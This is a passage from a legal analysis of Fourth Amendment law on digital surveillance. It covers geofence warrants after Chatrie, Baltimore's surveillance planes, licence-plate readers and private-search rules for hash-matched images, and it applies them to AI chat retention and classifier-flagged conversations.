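Kagan answered first that even a short period of location data can reveal a great deal. A single visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer is private, and a geofence lets officers pick such a place and see who visits. If Marta's husband learned that her phone had spent forty minutes at a family lawyer's office, he could guess why she was there from that visit alone.

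Her broader answer was that the Fourth Amendment has never been limited to intrusions that go "too far". An officer who opens a front door an inch and sees a rug has searched the house. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the case that produced the modern test of reasonable expectations, the police had recorded only 18 minutes of telephone calls. Whether something is a search also cannot depend on what it finds, since nobody knows that beforehand. The government had conceded that following a phone into a private home for two hours would "probably" be a search, but argued that Chatrie had not gone home. On Kagan's reasoning, that concession defeated the government's case, because the police could not have known where he had gone until they had the data.

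She also wrote that a time limit makes even less sense when officers can choose their few hours from an "all-encompassing database". With hindsight they can pick the hours that matter, so the limit barely restricts them. On her account, the threat to privacy comes from their ability to reach all of a person's movements.

In footnote 9, Kagan asked how a grace period would work. If the limit were six hours, an officer might request data from 6 a.m. to noon and again from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. If federal and state investigators were both on the case, the allowance might double. These questions closely match Kerr's about how to count time and which surveillance to group together.

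Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, supported the government and argued that Chatrie probably had no Fourth Amendment rights in the records, because he had chosen to turn Location History on. But he also urged the Court not to let the short period covered by the records decide the question. The majority agreed with him on that point but protected all of Chatrie's location history, where Kerr would have protected none of it. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, he called the opinion surprising and said that people may now have more constitutional privacy in what they do on their phones than in what they do at home.

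Kagan's opinion left *Knotts* in place, distinguishing it because the officers there had used a crude device on public roads. This is the least satisfying part of the opinion. Gorsuch asked why following a man digitally for an hour or two is a search when tailing him in person for the same time is not. The difference has to lie in the database, because the length of time is the same.

### The data that Chatrie gave to Google

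The government also relied on the third-party doctrine. It argued that Chatrie had let Google collect his location, and that people could live without the feature because only about a third of Google account holders had switched it on. Carpenter had no comparable choice, since a phone has to contact cell towers to work as a phone.

Kagan replied that Google repeatedly prompted users to turn the feature on and warned some that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, but did not tell them in the prompt how often it would record their position. She also doubted that any percentage could settle the matter. Government counsel had said the case would be "much closer" if 80% of active account holders had turned the feature on, which raises the question of whether a user's rights would change with an app's popularity.

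Her deeper objection was that almost everything people do on a smartphone involves agreeing to something. Sending an email, saving a photo and adding a calendar entry all place private material on a company's servers. If each opt-in ended people's protection, very little on a phone would be protected. She held that a phone user does not give up Fourth Amendment rights "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

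Commentators disagree about how far the Chatrie ruling reaches. Matthew Tokson, a law professor, wrote in Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026) that the third-party doctrine barely survives. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the ruling "narrow and incremental" and notes that the Court has still not fully explained why it treats bank records and dialled numbers differently from location data. The holding is narrow but much of the reasoning is broad, so lower courts can find support for either view.

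### Property, and the dissents

Gorsuch would abandon the reasonable expectations test, which he thinks judges can apply only by consulting their own intuitions. He asked instead whether the police had searched Chatrie's "papers" or "effects", the words the Fourth Amendment uses. Effects are personal property, and Google's terms called the location data "your information" and let the user edit, export or delete it. Virginia law also treats computer data as property. Leaving the data with Google did not make it Google's, just as a neighbour who looks after a dog does not come to own it.

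Alito answered that the police never received Chatrie's files. Google used the files to make a spreadsheet of where certain phones had been, and Alito argued that nobody owns the fact that Chatrie was at a credit union at a given time. If Chatrie had written a private memoir of his crimes, Alito said, the police could still ask the proofreader about it.

No other justice joined Gorsuch, although Chatrie's lawyers had put the property argument first. In *Chatrie and the Supreme Court's Embrace of Privacy Doctrine* (Dorf on Law, 2026), Tokson suggests that property law is too unsettled for digital records, and that a strict version would leave much sensitive data unprotected, including browsing records. Property arguments work best for data that the user can see and control. They would be much harder to make about a score that a company computes about someone without telling them.

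In dissent, Alito mainly argued on the merits that *Carpenter* had depended on a long record, sensitive places and unavoidable collection, and that *Chatrie* involved none of these. He accepted that time limits create awkward lines but blamed *Carpenter* for them. He also asked where the new line runs. Card payments can show which clinic a person visits and which church they give to, yet the police still need no warrant for bank records.

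He also argued that the Court should not have taken the case, since Google had already changed its system and the good-faith exception would keep Chatrie in prison anyway. Clarence Thomas joined only that part. Amy Coney Barrett joined the argument about precedent and wrote a few lines of her own, saying that she had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter* but that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements.

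### What the Fourth Circuit has to decide

A search can be lawful, so the justices sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant met the constitutional requirements of probable cause and particularity (a specific enough description of what the police could look for) at each of the three steps.

Chatrie called the first step a general warrant, the open-ended kind that the amendment's drafters meant to forbid, because Google had to check its whole database to find 19 phones. He compared it to opening every safe deposit box in a bank. The Fifth Circuit (2024) held geofence warrants unconstitutional, at least as the police used one in the case before it. Kerr argued in his brief that a warrant narrow enough in time and space is valid, and that the Midlothian warrant passed at the first step. He thought the second step was unclear.

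A former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (Mealey's, 2026) reported on 20 October that the court had scheduled argument, so it had not yet ruled.

Chatrie himself will probably gain nothing. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the good-faith exception will apply, as it did to Carpenter, whose 116-year sentence stood after he won at the Supreme Court. The Fourth Circuit could also rule on good faith without deciding whether the warrant was valid. That would be a pity, because that question matters to everyone else whose phone's location is in a database.

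### Whether courts still need to count

*Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, by the law firm Stevens & Lee, suggests that the decision "may spell the practical end" of the mosaic theory. If collecting two hours of location data is a search, nobody needs to work out whether collecting two days of it is. Solove, on his blog TeachPrivacy, likewise stresses Kagan's statement that the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of the quality or quantity of the information.

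This must be right for location records that the police demand from a company. It goes too far as a general rule, because Kagan's sentence begins "where the Fourth Amendment applies", and something else has to establish that it applies. In this case *Carpenter* did, based on the whole of a person's movements. The mosaic idea still explains why location data is private, but courts don't have to measure the mosaic in each case.

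Tokson thinks the Court went too far in its criticism of counting how long surveillance lasts. He agrees that duration doesn't matter when the police search stored records, because being able to choose any hours opens a person's whole life to inspection. But an officer may lawfully photograph a house from the pavement, while a hidden camera on a utility pole that films the same house for a year seems different, and only the duration separates them. A court that ignores duration must either forbid the photograph or permit the year of filming. If it tries to draw a line in between, it faces Kerr's questions again.

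### Whether the ruling covers only location

The holding refers only to location information from phones. A lower court could follow it and still let the police obtain shopping or payment records without a warrant. Alito conceded that a person's Google searches and Venmo payments fall within the third-party doctrine and that the decision does not, on its face, change this. He expected the limit to last about as long as those in *Carpenter* had.

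He has a point, since the majority's reasons are hard to limit to location data. Kagan compared Location History to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which people regard as their own even though a company stores them. She probably would not have used emails to explain why location is private if she thought emails were less private. The Court ruled only on location data, but its reasoning makes that limit a poor guide to how it would rule next. Later courts will have to decide whether chat logs, which resemble emails more than location data, get the same protection.

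Judges may face the question sooner in cases about search terms. Police have asked Google to identify everyone who searched for a certain phrase, and the UNC School of Government expects *Chatrie* to bear on such warrants. As in *Chatrie*, one query runs against the data of a very large number of people, but the data is words rather than location.

### Whether the problem is the store

On a different reading, the ruling depends on the police having access to a searchable store of data, however little they take from it. NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, presents the ruling to its members partly in this way, saying that a short time window is no check on officers who can choose the time and place from a "virtual panopticon". Panopticon is Kagan's word, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where unseen guards can watch any inmate.

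A large advantage of this reading is that it answers Gorsuch. An officer who tails a man for two hours must first choose him and learns nothing about his movements last month, whereas an officer with access to the database has, in effect, already tailed everybody. Gray and Citron's 2013 proposal followed much the same logic, as did the passages in *Carpenter* about travelling back in time to retrace a person's movements.

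It has two weaknesses. First, Kagan wrote that refusing a grace period made "all the more sense" given the database, which is how lawyers introduce a supporting reason. Second, a store cannot be enough by itself. A bank's archive of card payments is large, searchable and decades deep, but the police can obtain it without a warrant. The store matters when its records are also revealing and the customer has not really shared them, in *Carpenter*'s sense of sharing.

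If the reading is right, the length of the archive should matter even though the length of the request does not. If a company kept only the last two hours of each phone's movements, officers who asked for them would still see who was at the clinic, so Kagan's first argument would apply in full. Her argument about hindsight would mostly not apply, since officers would have hardly any past to choose from. The justices did not have to decide such a case, because Google had kept everything. The dispute over Baltimore's surveillance plane comes closer to that question.

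### Whom these cases restrain

All five cases concern what the police obtained, and none restricts what a company may collect, keep or compare for its own purposes. Google recorded the movements of hundreds of millions of people every two minutes, and nobody in *Chatrie* asked the justices to stop it. Kagan used Google's pushy prompts to show that users had not really consented to share their data with the police, but Google faced no penalty as a result.

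Whether a computation is a search can depend on who orders it. At step one, Google checked the whole Location History database for phones near the credit union. Gorsuch counted this as a search by the government because officers had compelled it. If Google had run the same query on its own initiative to count the people walking past a café, the Fourth Amendment would not have applied.

A company's control over data can help or harm its users. Google demanded warrants before any court required them, and it objected to about 3,000 geofence warrants as too broad, though judges had signed them all. The police did not pursue 2,500 of those, according to *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning* (Lopez, 2026). Lopez, a law professor and former Justice Department official, fears that courts may end up protecting users less than Google did, because they usually consider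 whether a search was legal after it has shown someone to be guilty.

But another company can sell the data Google refused to hand over. Just Security notes that *Chatrie* does not address officials who buy location data from brokers, and a Senate bill, S. 4082, would limit such purchases. Google had already moved Location History onto users' phones in July 2025, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Many other apps still keep location records on their servers.

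## Baltimore's surveillance plane and limits on how long data is kept

Unlike Google in *Chatrie*, the Baltimore police had promised to delete most of their data after 45 days. A private company collected the data, in pictures that showed each person as a single dot. The full Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland as well as Virginia, had to decide whether looking at such records was a search.

### What the planes recorded

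In August 2016, news reports revealed that Baltimore police had been filming the city from planes for months without telling the public. The police stopped after a public outcry, then openly brought the program back in 2020 as a six-month trial. Persistent Surveillance Systems, an Ohio company, flew the planes and employed the analysts under a contract with the police. A private foundation paid for the program.

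According to the Fourth Circuit's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the planes flew at least 40 hours a week and, in good weather, covered about 90% of the city for some 12 hours a day. Their cameras took one picture a second, each showing roughly 32 square miles. The contract allowed only daylight pictures at a resolution of one pixel per person or vehicle, which made people appear as blurred dots in enlarged pictures. The equipment could have done more, so both limits were the city's choice.

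Police could ask for an analysis after a murder or attempted murder, a shooting with injuries, an armed robbery or a carjacking. A team of 15 to 25 analysts then followed the dots from the scene backwards and forwards in time. Their reports could cover where each person came from and went, whom they met, and where those people went next. A first briefing took up to 18 hours and a fuller report up to 72. The company could track people live only in an emergency, at the police commissioner's written request.

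### Forty-five days on paper

The contract said the company would keep images for 45 days but did not require anyone to delete them afterwards. Reports, and the images that went with them, could be kept until the court cases had ended and the time limits for prosecution had expired.

Auditors from New York University's law school, brought in by the city, found that the company kept everything for the first three months because of technical problems and officers not knowing the system. After that, it kept a whole day's images indefinitely whenever the police asked about a crime that the planes had recorded. Baltimore has so much serious crime that the company kept the images from most days, and officers could use them in other investigations.

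The planes stopped flying on 31 October 2020, so under a strict 45-day rule the last ordinary images should have been deleted by mid-December. In January 2021 the police and the company still had nearly 6.7 million images. They then deleted all but 14.2%, keeping only pictures taken close to the tracks in about 200 cases. They could presumably have trimmed the images this way from the beginning, and the exception for investigations would then have weakened the rule much less.

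### From dots to names

Baltimore activists sued before the first flight. The trial judge refused to stop the programme because the dots were anonymous and nobody could follow them overnight. A three-judge panel of the Fourth Circuit agreed, but on 24 June 2021 the full court reversed that decision by eight votes to seven. By then the city had cancelled the contract, and the dispute was over the records that the police still held.

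Chief Judge Roger Gregory, writing for the majority, began with the fact that people tend to follow routines. If a dot goes into a house in the evening and stays there, analysts can return to that house in the next morning's pictures and follow whoever comes out. The activists had submitted research on the anonymized phone locations of about 1.5 million people, in which four randomly chosen points were enough to single out 95% of them. Baltimore's analysts would have more to go on than random points, since they would know about the crime and could use other police records. The contract listed street cameras, gunshot detectors and licence plate readers as systems to connect to the company's software. If analysts lost track of a car after dark, a plate reader could find it again the next day.

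The trial judge had objected that the activists were combining several separate police methods into one search, which is a version of Kerr's question about which steps to group. Gregory replied that the only search occurred when the police looked at the aerial images. He added that the other records mattered because they showed how much that search could reveal. He noted that officers in *Carpenter* had also needed other information to turn a list of phone masts into an account of a man's movements.

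This answer is neat because it spares judges from adding up a series of steps. But it has the odd consequence that whether the police need a warrant to look at one set of records may depend on what else they have. Looking at the same blurred pictures could be a search in Baltimore but not in a town with no other cameras.

Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson wrote the main dissent and spent much of it arguing that the case was moot and that the court should have waited for more evidence. Only five of the seven dissenters signed the part defending the flights under the Fourth Amendment. Wilkinson wrote that the planes could not see indoors, so when one dot entered a building and another came out, analysts could not tell whether it was the same person. He added that every track ended by nightfall and that analysts needed hours of work to reconstruct a couple of hours of someone's day, whereas phone records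 are cheap and easy to use. He also compared the flights to drunk-driving checkpoints, since the police were not pursuing a particular person, and pointed out that 335 people had been murdered in Baltimore in 2020.

Wilkinson makes a good point about buildings. If Marta lives in a block of forty flats, a dot that leaves by the front door at nine could be her, her husband or any of the neighbours. Gregory's method works much better on a house with one or two residents.

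But the auditors also reported that analysts had watched the home of a suspect's mother over two days and followed one vehicle over three days through eleven stops. The city explained that when it denied tracking people over several days, it had meant tracking them without interruption. Gregory did not rely on the audit, which was not part of the trial record, but it suggests that his view of how the police would use the system was more accurate than the trial judge's.

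### Cameras that read licence plates

An automatic licence plate reader photographs passing cars and records each plate number with the time and place. Its coverage has far larger gaps than the planes' did, because it records only the cars that drive past it, but a plate number can usually be traced directly to the car's owner.

Massachusetts has had four license plate readers on the two bridges to Cape Cod since 2015, according to the Boston Bar Association's *Commonwealth v. McCarthy*. The state kept the records for a year. Police who suspected Jason McCarthy of bringing heroin onto the Cape listed every time his car had crossed the bridges between 1 December 2016 and 12 February 2017, and found that he had driven onto the Cape on 48 different days. In *Commonwealth vs. Jason J. McCarthy* (2020), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court accepted that drivers have a right to privacy in the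 whole of their public movements and that widespread use of plate readers could violate it, but held that four cameras on two bridges did not. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy called the case a good example of why the mosaic theory is unworkable, presumably because the judges did not say how many cameras would be enough.

Police in Norfolk, Virginia, use many more cameras, 176 in 75 clusters, according to *Judge dismisses case alleging use of Flock cameras in Virginia city* (2026), from the campaign site Ban the Cams. The cameras come from Flock Safety, the leading supplier of plate readers. Two residents, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued the city. WHRO (2026), the local public broadcaster, reported that the cameras had photographed Schmidt's car 475 times and Arrington's 325 times in four and a half months. That is between two and four pictures of each car a day, compared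 with an average of 101 location points a day for Timothy Carpenter's phone.

In 2025 the court let the lawsuit over Norfolk's cameras go ahead because a reasonable person could believe that the system violated society's expectations of privacy, according to a passage that the plaintiffs' lawyers at the Institute for Justice (2025) quote. The city won in January 2026 because its cameras did not capture the whole of anyone's movements. The judge did not say when a network would become too large, only that in Norfolk the answer was "not today". The Congressional Research Service quotes a federal judge who expected linked cameras, perhaps with artificial intelligence, to go too far at some point and asked when that would be.

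The Norfolk case is now before the Fourth Circuit, which also decided the Baltimore case. The Policing Project, which audited Baltimore's planes, has filed a brief supporting the residents (*Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, 2026). The privacy organisation EPIC (2026) argues that police combine plate records with other data to infer who people are, which is Gregory's reasoning applied to cars. The trial judge ruled before *Chatrie*, so the appeal judges have guidance that the lower court lacked (WV MetroNews, *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?*, 2026).

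One trial judge has already used it. In May 2026 a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, looked up Melisa Kyle's car in Flock's national database and got a month of records, with more than fifty sightings in several states. He then found a large quantity of methamphetamine in the car. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) reports that his only ground for suspicion at the time of the search was her California plate, and that he had entered "traffic violation" as the reason without having seen one. Judge Sara Hill threw out the evidence on 1 October. She accepted that cameras show less than phones do, but objected to a system that records everybody and lets the police look up anyone later (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*).

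Most courts still disagree with her. The next day a California judge dismissed a challenge to San Jose's cameras under the state constitution. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in late November Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, rejected Hill's reasoning. Lewis thought that each record was only a snapshot of a car on a public road, and that a court must not "speculate about what the future may hold" for the technology. By September, a challenge to plate readers in Illinois had also reached the federal appeals court in Chicago (Bilyk, 2026, *Chicago appeals court to weigh in*).

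Hill and Lewis disagree partly over whether to judge a system by what it can do, as Hill does, or by what it has done so far. Hill's approach suits a network that grows every month, because otherwise courts would approve each new camera on the grounds that the last one was lawful. But Lewis has a point that a judge who rules on future cameras is guessing.

### Whether deleting data early solves the problem

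Deleting records early seems like a simple way to prevent harm from aggregation, since combining records does harm only when there are enough of them.

The rulings give this argument little support. Massachusetts won even though it kept its plate records for a year, and Baltimore lost despite promising to keep its data for only 45 days. The difference was coverage. The four Massachusetts cameras, on two bridges, recorded very little of anyone's life, while Baltimore's planes recorded most daytime movement in the city. Gregory counted the 45 days against the police because they could look back that far, so anyone who became a suspect had, in effect, been followed for the previous six weeks.

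A much shorter retention period would have made a difference. If the company had erased every image at nightfall, analysts could not have gone back to a house and resumed tracking someone from there the next morning, and the record would have been about as fragmented as Wilkinson said it was. It would have shown one day of a person's life, which is too little to reveal their habits. After *Chatrie*, even that might count as a search. Thirty days is far longer, and is two days more than the police tracked Antoine Jones's Jeep.

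Early deletion also does little for someone being searched for now. In May 2025, authorities in Texas searched 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The local sheriff said that her family feared she would bleed to death and that the search was for her safety. Whatever the motive, they needed only her latest sightings, which even a one-week limit would have preserved. In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, Tokson (2026) mentions numerous reports of police officers using plate readers to stalk women, and says that more than 80 cities have cancelled or declined to renew their contracts. If Marta's husband were an officer with access to the system, he could find out where she had gone from yesterday's records alone.

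Deleting surveillance data rarely deletes the results drawn from it. Baltimore kept its 200 investigation briefings after erasing most of the pictures. In Massachusetts, the cameras' email alerts to officers could stay on the mail server indefinitely, even if the database was erased. ChatGPT's safety summaries and the classifier scores that Anthropic keeps for seven years raise the same problem.

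### Thirty days of chats

A provider that keeps conversations for 30 days can go back and read what any user wrote in that time, even if nobody suspected that user at the time. Baltimore's analysts could similarly pick a dot in the aerial footage and rewind to see where it had been.

Chats are easier to link to a person than dots are. A consumer account usually comes with an email address, and the conversations may contain names, employers and illnesses, so nobody has to trace the user to a house. Wilkinson's argument about labour also doesn't hold for chats. Following dots around Baltimore took a team of analysts working two shifts a day, but a classifier can read every conversation and compare it with the user's earlier ones at little cost. The Massachusetts court quoted Alito's remark in *Jones* that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were practical ones; chat logs have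 hardly any practical protection left.

Anthropic's exceptions to its 30-day rule are narrower than Baltimore's. A single robbery led Baltimore to keep a day of everyone's movements, while Anthropic can keep material for longer when its classifiers flag it. But how much this protects users depends on how often that happens, and Baltimore's experience is a reason to ask Anthropic for the flag rate.

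Challenges to license plate readers fail mainly because, as judges repeatedly note, anyone by the road can see a car go past. That reason does not apply to chats, since no bystander can see Marta ask about custody. A government lawyer would have to rely on the third-party doctrine instead.

The largest difference between the planes and Anthropic's 30-day log is that the police commissioned the planes. They hired the company, chose the crimes and received the reports, so the trial judge treated the company as a state actor, and its being private did not affect whether there was a search. Gregory contrasted this with *Carpenter*, where phone companies had gathered the data for their own purposes and the police asked for it afterwards. Anthropic's log is like the phone companies' records, so the Fourth Amendment would normally matter only once the police asked for it.

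Plate readers fall somewhere in between. Flock is a private company with its own database, but it built the system largely to sell to the police. Other private firms and homeowners also run plate readers and share what they collect with officers, according to briefs in the McCarthy case. Someone who collects data for their own reasons and regularly hands it over is harder to classify than Baltimore's contractor was. An AI provider that reports users to the police could be similarly hard to classify.

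## Scanning for child abuse images: when a company's search counts as the government's

Email and cloud storage companies report large numbers of customers to the authorities, mostly over images of child sexual abuse. Google sent 547,875 such reports in 2020, according to the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026). Some of those customers have argued in court that the company was searching on the government's behalf. Their cases are the closest American law has come to ruling on AI providers that monitor chats. Courts have nearly always rejected the argument. Defendants have done better with the narrower complaint that a police officer opened a file nobody at the company had looked at.

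### The private search rule

In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), private individuals broke into the office of a businessman, McDowell, took his papers, and passed them to the Justice Department, which had played no part in the theft. The Supreme Court let the government keep the papers because no official had searched anything. McDowell could still sue the people who had taken them.

*United States v. Jacobsen* (1984) settled what officers may do with the results of a private search. FedEx employees opened a damaged package, found white powder in plastic bags inside a tube, and called in a federal drug agent. The agent examined the contents again without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because he was virtually certain to find nothing significant that the employees hadn't already found.

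In *Walter v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that the FBI should have obtained a warrant before projecting a shipment of obscene films. The shipment had been delivered to the wrong address. The people who opened it read the explicit descriptions on the boxes and held a film up to the light, but couldn't make out the images. FBI agents then projected the films and confirmed what the recipients had suspected from the boxes.

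Without a warrant, officers may repeat a private search but not extend it. Suppose a provider's staff compared Marta's five chats for the company's own reasons, worked out that she was about to leave, and told the police without being asked. The Fourth Amendment would not apply to the comparison or the tip, even under the mosaic theory, because the company would have done all the gathering.

### Matching pictures, and the duty to report

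Google's scanning begins when a trained reviewer looks at an image and decides that it shows child sexual abuse. Software then turns the file into a hash value, a string of letters and numbers that works as a fingerprint, and Google stores the hash without the picture. When customers upload files, Google computes their hashes and looks for matches.

With the strictest kind of hash, any change to a file changes the hash value, so a match means that two files are identical. Other systems tolerate differences, such as Google's video tool, which can flag a file if any part of it matches known footage, even if the footage has been slightly altered or mixed with other material. Reviewers check some matches, and others go straight into a report.

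Federal law requires a provider that actually knows of child abuse images to report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit organisation that passes the reports to the police. Under the same statute, providers do not have to search for the images. The reporting duty also applies to AI companies. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company keeps images flagged as possible child abuse for manual review and reporting, even for customers whose data it otherwise does not store. The duty does not cover other dangers, so a provider that reports a user's threat to shoot somebody does so by choice.

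### When a company becomes the government's agent

The Supreme Court's main case on this question, *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), was about drug and alcohol tests for railway workers. Federal rules required tests after serious accidents and allowed railways to run others. The justices treated even the optional tests as the government's because the rules overrode union agreements that stood in the way, gave officials a right to the results and penalised workers who refused. A private search can therefore count as the government's even if the government didn't order it.

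Lower courts have made this into a working test. Under the Tenth Circuit's decision in *United States v. Rosenschein* (2025), a defendant must show both that the government knew of the search and went along with it, and that the searcher meant to help the police rather than pursue its own ends.

Guy Rosenschein had uploaded illegal images to Chatstep, a chatroom site that scanned uploads with PhotoDNA, Microsoft's matching program. He lost on the second question. Chatstep had started checking uploads because it feared for its reputation, users and advertising. It found PhotoDNA through a web search and had to apply twice to use it. NCMEC emailed the company several times about joining its reporting system, but Chatstep took about a year to sign up.

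Chatstep had given the government direct access to its logs, and the judges generously accepted this as a business decision because it saved the company time. Almost any help a company gives the police saves somebody time, so a court that applied this reasoning consistently would rarely find that a company was the government's agent.

The Second Circuit rejected a similar claim about the messaging app Kik in 2025. Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, reports that the defendant had not shown that NCMEC was involved in Kik's decision to use PhotoDNA. General encouragement from officials is therefore unlikely to be enough to make a company's search count as the government's.

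In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), however, the Tenth Circuit treated NCMEC itself as part of the government or its agent, because Congress funds it to fight child exploitation and it collects tips partly to help the police. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on that court, wrote the opinion. AOL's software had matched one of four attachments to an email. NCMEC opened the email and all four attachments, which risked exposing private, lawful material that AOL had never examined.

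The Project for Privacy & Surveillance Accountability (2026), a campaign group, argues that the companies are government agents too, because the law coerces them. A provider that fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first violation and $1 million for later ones. But the fines apply only to failing to report material that a company has found, so a company that never scanned would owe nothing. The group's argument about lawsuits is stronger. If courts might hold companies liable for illegal material that they failed to stop, not scanning is risky, and companies have less freedom under the statute than they appear to have.

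### Who opened the file

In the typical disputed case, software finds a match, nobody at the company or at NCMEC looks at the file, and a police officer opens it without a warrant. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits allow this, as does the Eleventh since *United States v. Brillhart* (9 July 2026). The Ninth Circuit (*United States v. Wilson*, 2021), the Second (*United States v. Maher*, 2024) and the Fourth (*United States v. Lowers*, 2026) require a warrant.

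| Case | What company staff had seen | Who opened the disputed files | Warrant needed? | Could prosecutors use the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ackerman*, Tenth Circuit | Nothing in the email | NCMEC | Yes | The court sent the case back |
| *Miller* (2020), Sixth Circuit | Other copies of the files | A detective | No | Yes |
| *Wilson*, Ninth Circuit | Other copies of the files | An officer | Yes | No |
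| *Maher*, Second Circuit | Another copy of the file | State police | Yes | Yes, because the police acted in good faith |
| *Lowers*, Fourth Circuit | 31 of the 156 files, and copies or near copies of the rest | A detective, who opened at least three of the rest | Yes | Yes, because the link to the later evidence was too weak |
| *Brillhart*, Eleventh Circuit | Three of four files, and another copy of the fourth | A police officer | No | Yes |
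| *Johnson*, D.C. Circuit | Other copies, possibly not identical | A detective | Left open | Yes |

The courts that side with the police rely on the accuracy of hash matching. They put the chance that two different files share a hash value at less than one in a billion, so they reason that an officer who opens a matched file learns nothing the company didn't already know. The Eleventh Circuit added that a computer is less likely to confuse two pictures than a person comparing them by eye.

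The Fourth Circuit's judges questioned this at the hearing. The government's lawyer told them that the odds of a false match were about one in 9.2 quintillion, but when they asked which expert in the record had said so, the lawyer admitted that there was none. In a statement in the record, a Google employee said that the system also looks for "very similar" pictures.

The stricter courts also object in principle, comparing a digital file to a sealed envelope. They say a hash match, like the descriptions on the film boxes in *Walter*, is good evidence of the contents but no substitute for looking at them. They add that because Fourth Amendment rights are personal, an employee who once examined another customer's copy has not examined the defendant's. The Eleventh Circuit replied that a hash, unlike a label on the outside, is calculated from the file's entire contents.

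When the files are identical, the Eleventh Circuit is right that an officer learns little by opening the reported one. But requiring a warrant, as the stricter courts do, also burdens the police very little. A match will usually give them enough for a warrant, and the reported file will still be there when they get it. In *Lowers*, Google had copied all 156 files and sent them, and more than seven months passed before the detective opened any.

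The government has also argued that customers lose their privacy when they accept terms that let the company scan. The Fourth Circuit compared those customers to hotel guests, who know that a cleaner has a key but do not expect the police to let themselves in. The Volokh Conspiracy welcomed the same conclusion in *Maher*, because a contract between a customer and a company cannot settle what the government may do. *Chatrie* further weakens the government's argument, because Kagan refused to treat opting in as giving up rights.

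The D.C. Circuit's case shows how confused officers can be about whether they need a warrant. Google's software sent 19 reports about Stephen Johnson, with about 220 files that no employee had viewed. A detective opened three or four of them. A prosecutor then told him to ask for a warrant, but the magistrate judge refused to sign one because he thought it unnecessary, and the detective opened the rest. The appeal judges ruled on 31 July that the detective had relied on that refusal in good faith, but they did not decide whether he had needed a warrant. Google's video tool accepts altered copies as matches, and the judges knew of no court that had applied the private search rule to an inexact match.

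Wisconsin's supreme court may have come close in January 2026. Snapchat's software had flagged a 16-second video in Michael Gasper's account, and a police officer was the first person to watch it. In the ruling, available on FindLaw, the court found a "virtual certainty" that police would see nothing significant beyond what Snapchat's scan had revealed. But Snapchat used PhotoDNA, which Microsoft designed to recognise pictures even after someone has resized or slightly changed them. Gasper asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear his case, and its docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) lists his petition for the justices' conference of 28 September.

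### A flagged chat that nobody has read

AI providers mostly check chats to stop misuse of their own products, a motive at least as independent of the government as Chatstep's. Appeals courts have ruled consistently enough on this point that a user who challenged voluntary monitoring under the Fourth Amendment would almost certainly lose.

The outcome is less certain once the provider sends something to the police. First, it is unclear whether the law protects the user's chats at all. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, which the law firm Perkins Coie published before *Chatrie*, reports that a panel of lawyers thought police need a warrant for chat logs. The panel warned that the user's claim could be weaker if the chatbot passes text through other companies' plug-ins. *Chatrie* strengthens the panel's main argument but does not decide whether police need a warrant for chat logs.

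No appeal court has ruled on whether police need a warrant when a classifier flags a chat, the provider forwards it automatically, and an officer is the first person to read it. If the user does have protection, the reasoning on both sides of the image cases implies that police need one.

A hash match works because a person has already judged the same picture. No reviewer has already judged a copy of Marta's chats, because she wrote them herself. The classifier can only estimate from her wording that a chat belongs in some category, and an officer who opened it would learn a great deal that nobody at the company knew. Even the Eleventh Circuit relied on the earlier human review, and it left open whether a private search must involve a human. The court answered the comparison with *Walter* by treating a hash as more than a label. Even if that is right, a classifier's output, such as "weapons,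 high severity", is only a label.

Prosecutors could point to a passage in the Gasper ruling. Courthouse News reports that the judges thought PhotoDNA's reliability would not matter, because police break no rule by re-examining an item that a private party has wrongly judged to be illegal. Taken literally, this would excuse a mistaken classifier. The reasoning makes more sense when somebody has examined the item. If the provider has misjudged a chat that nobody has read, the officer who reads it discovers the mistake and so learns something new.

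A second argument is that a test showing only whether something is contraband invades no legitimate privacy interest. *Jacobsen* also approved a chemical test on the powder for this reason, since the test could show only whether it was cocaine. The trial judge in *Lowers* extended the argument to hash matches by comparing them with sniffer dogs. The Fourth Circuit rejected this, because even strong evidence that a container holds contraband does not let police open it without a warrant. The argument is even weaker for chats. Possessing a picture of child abuse is a crime in itself, but a chat about sleeping tablets or viruses is usually lawful, and opening it exposes far more than whether it contains something illegal.

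### A chat that an employee has read

If a reviewer at the company reads a flagged chat and writes to the police about it, the police may read both the letter and the chat, because reading the chat would only repeat what the reviewer did. *Jacobsen* covers this situation more directly than any other way a chat might reach the police. A federal privacy statute separately limits what providers may disclose.

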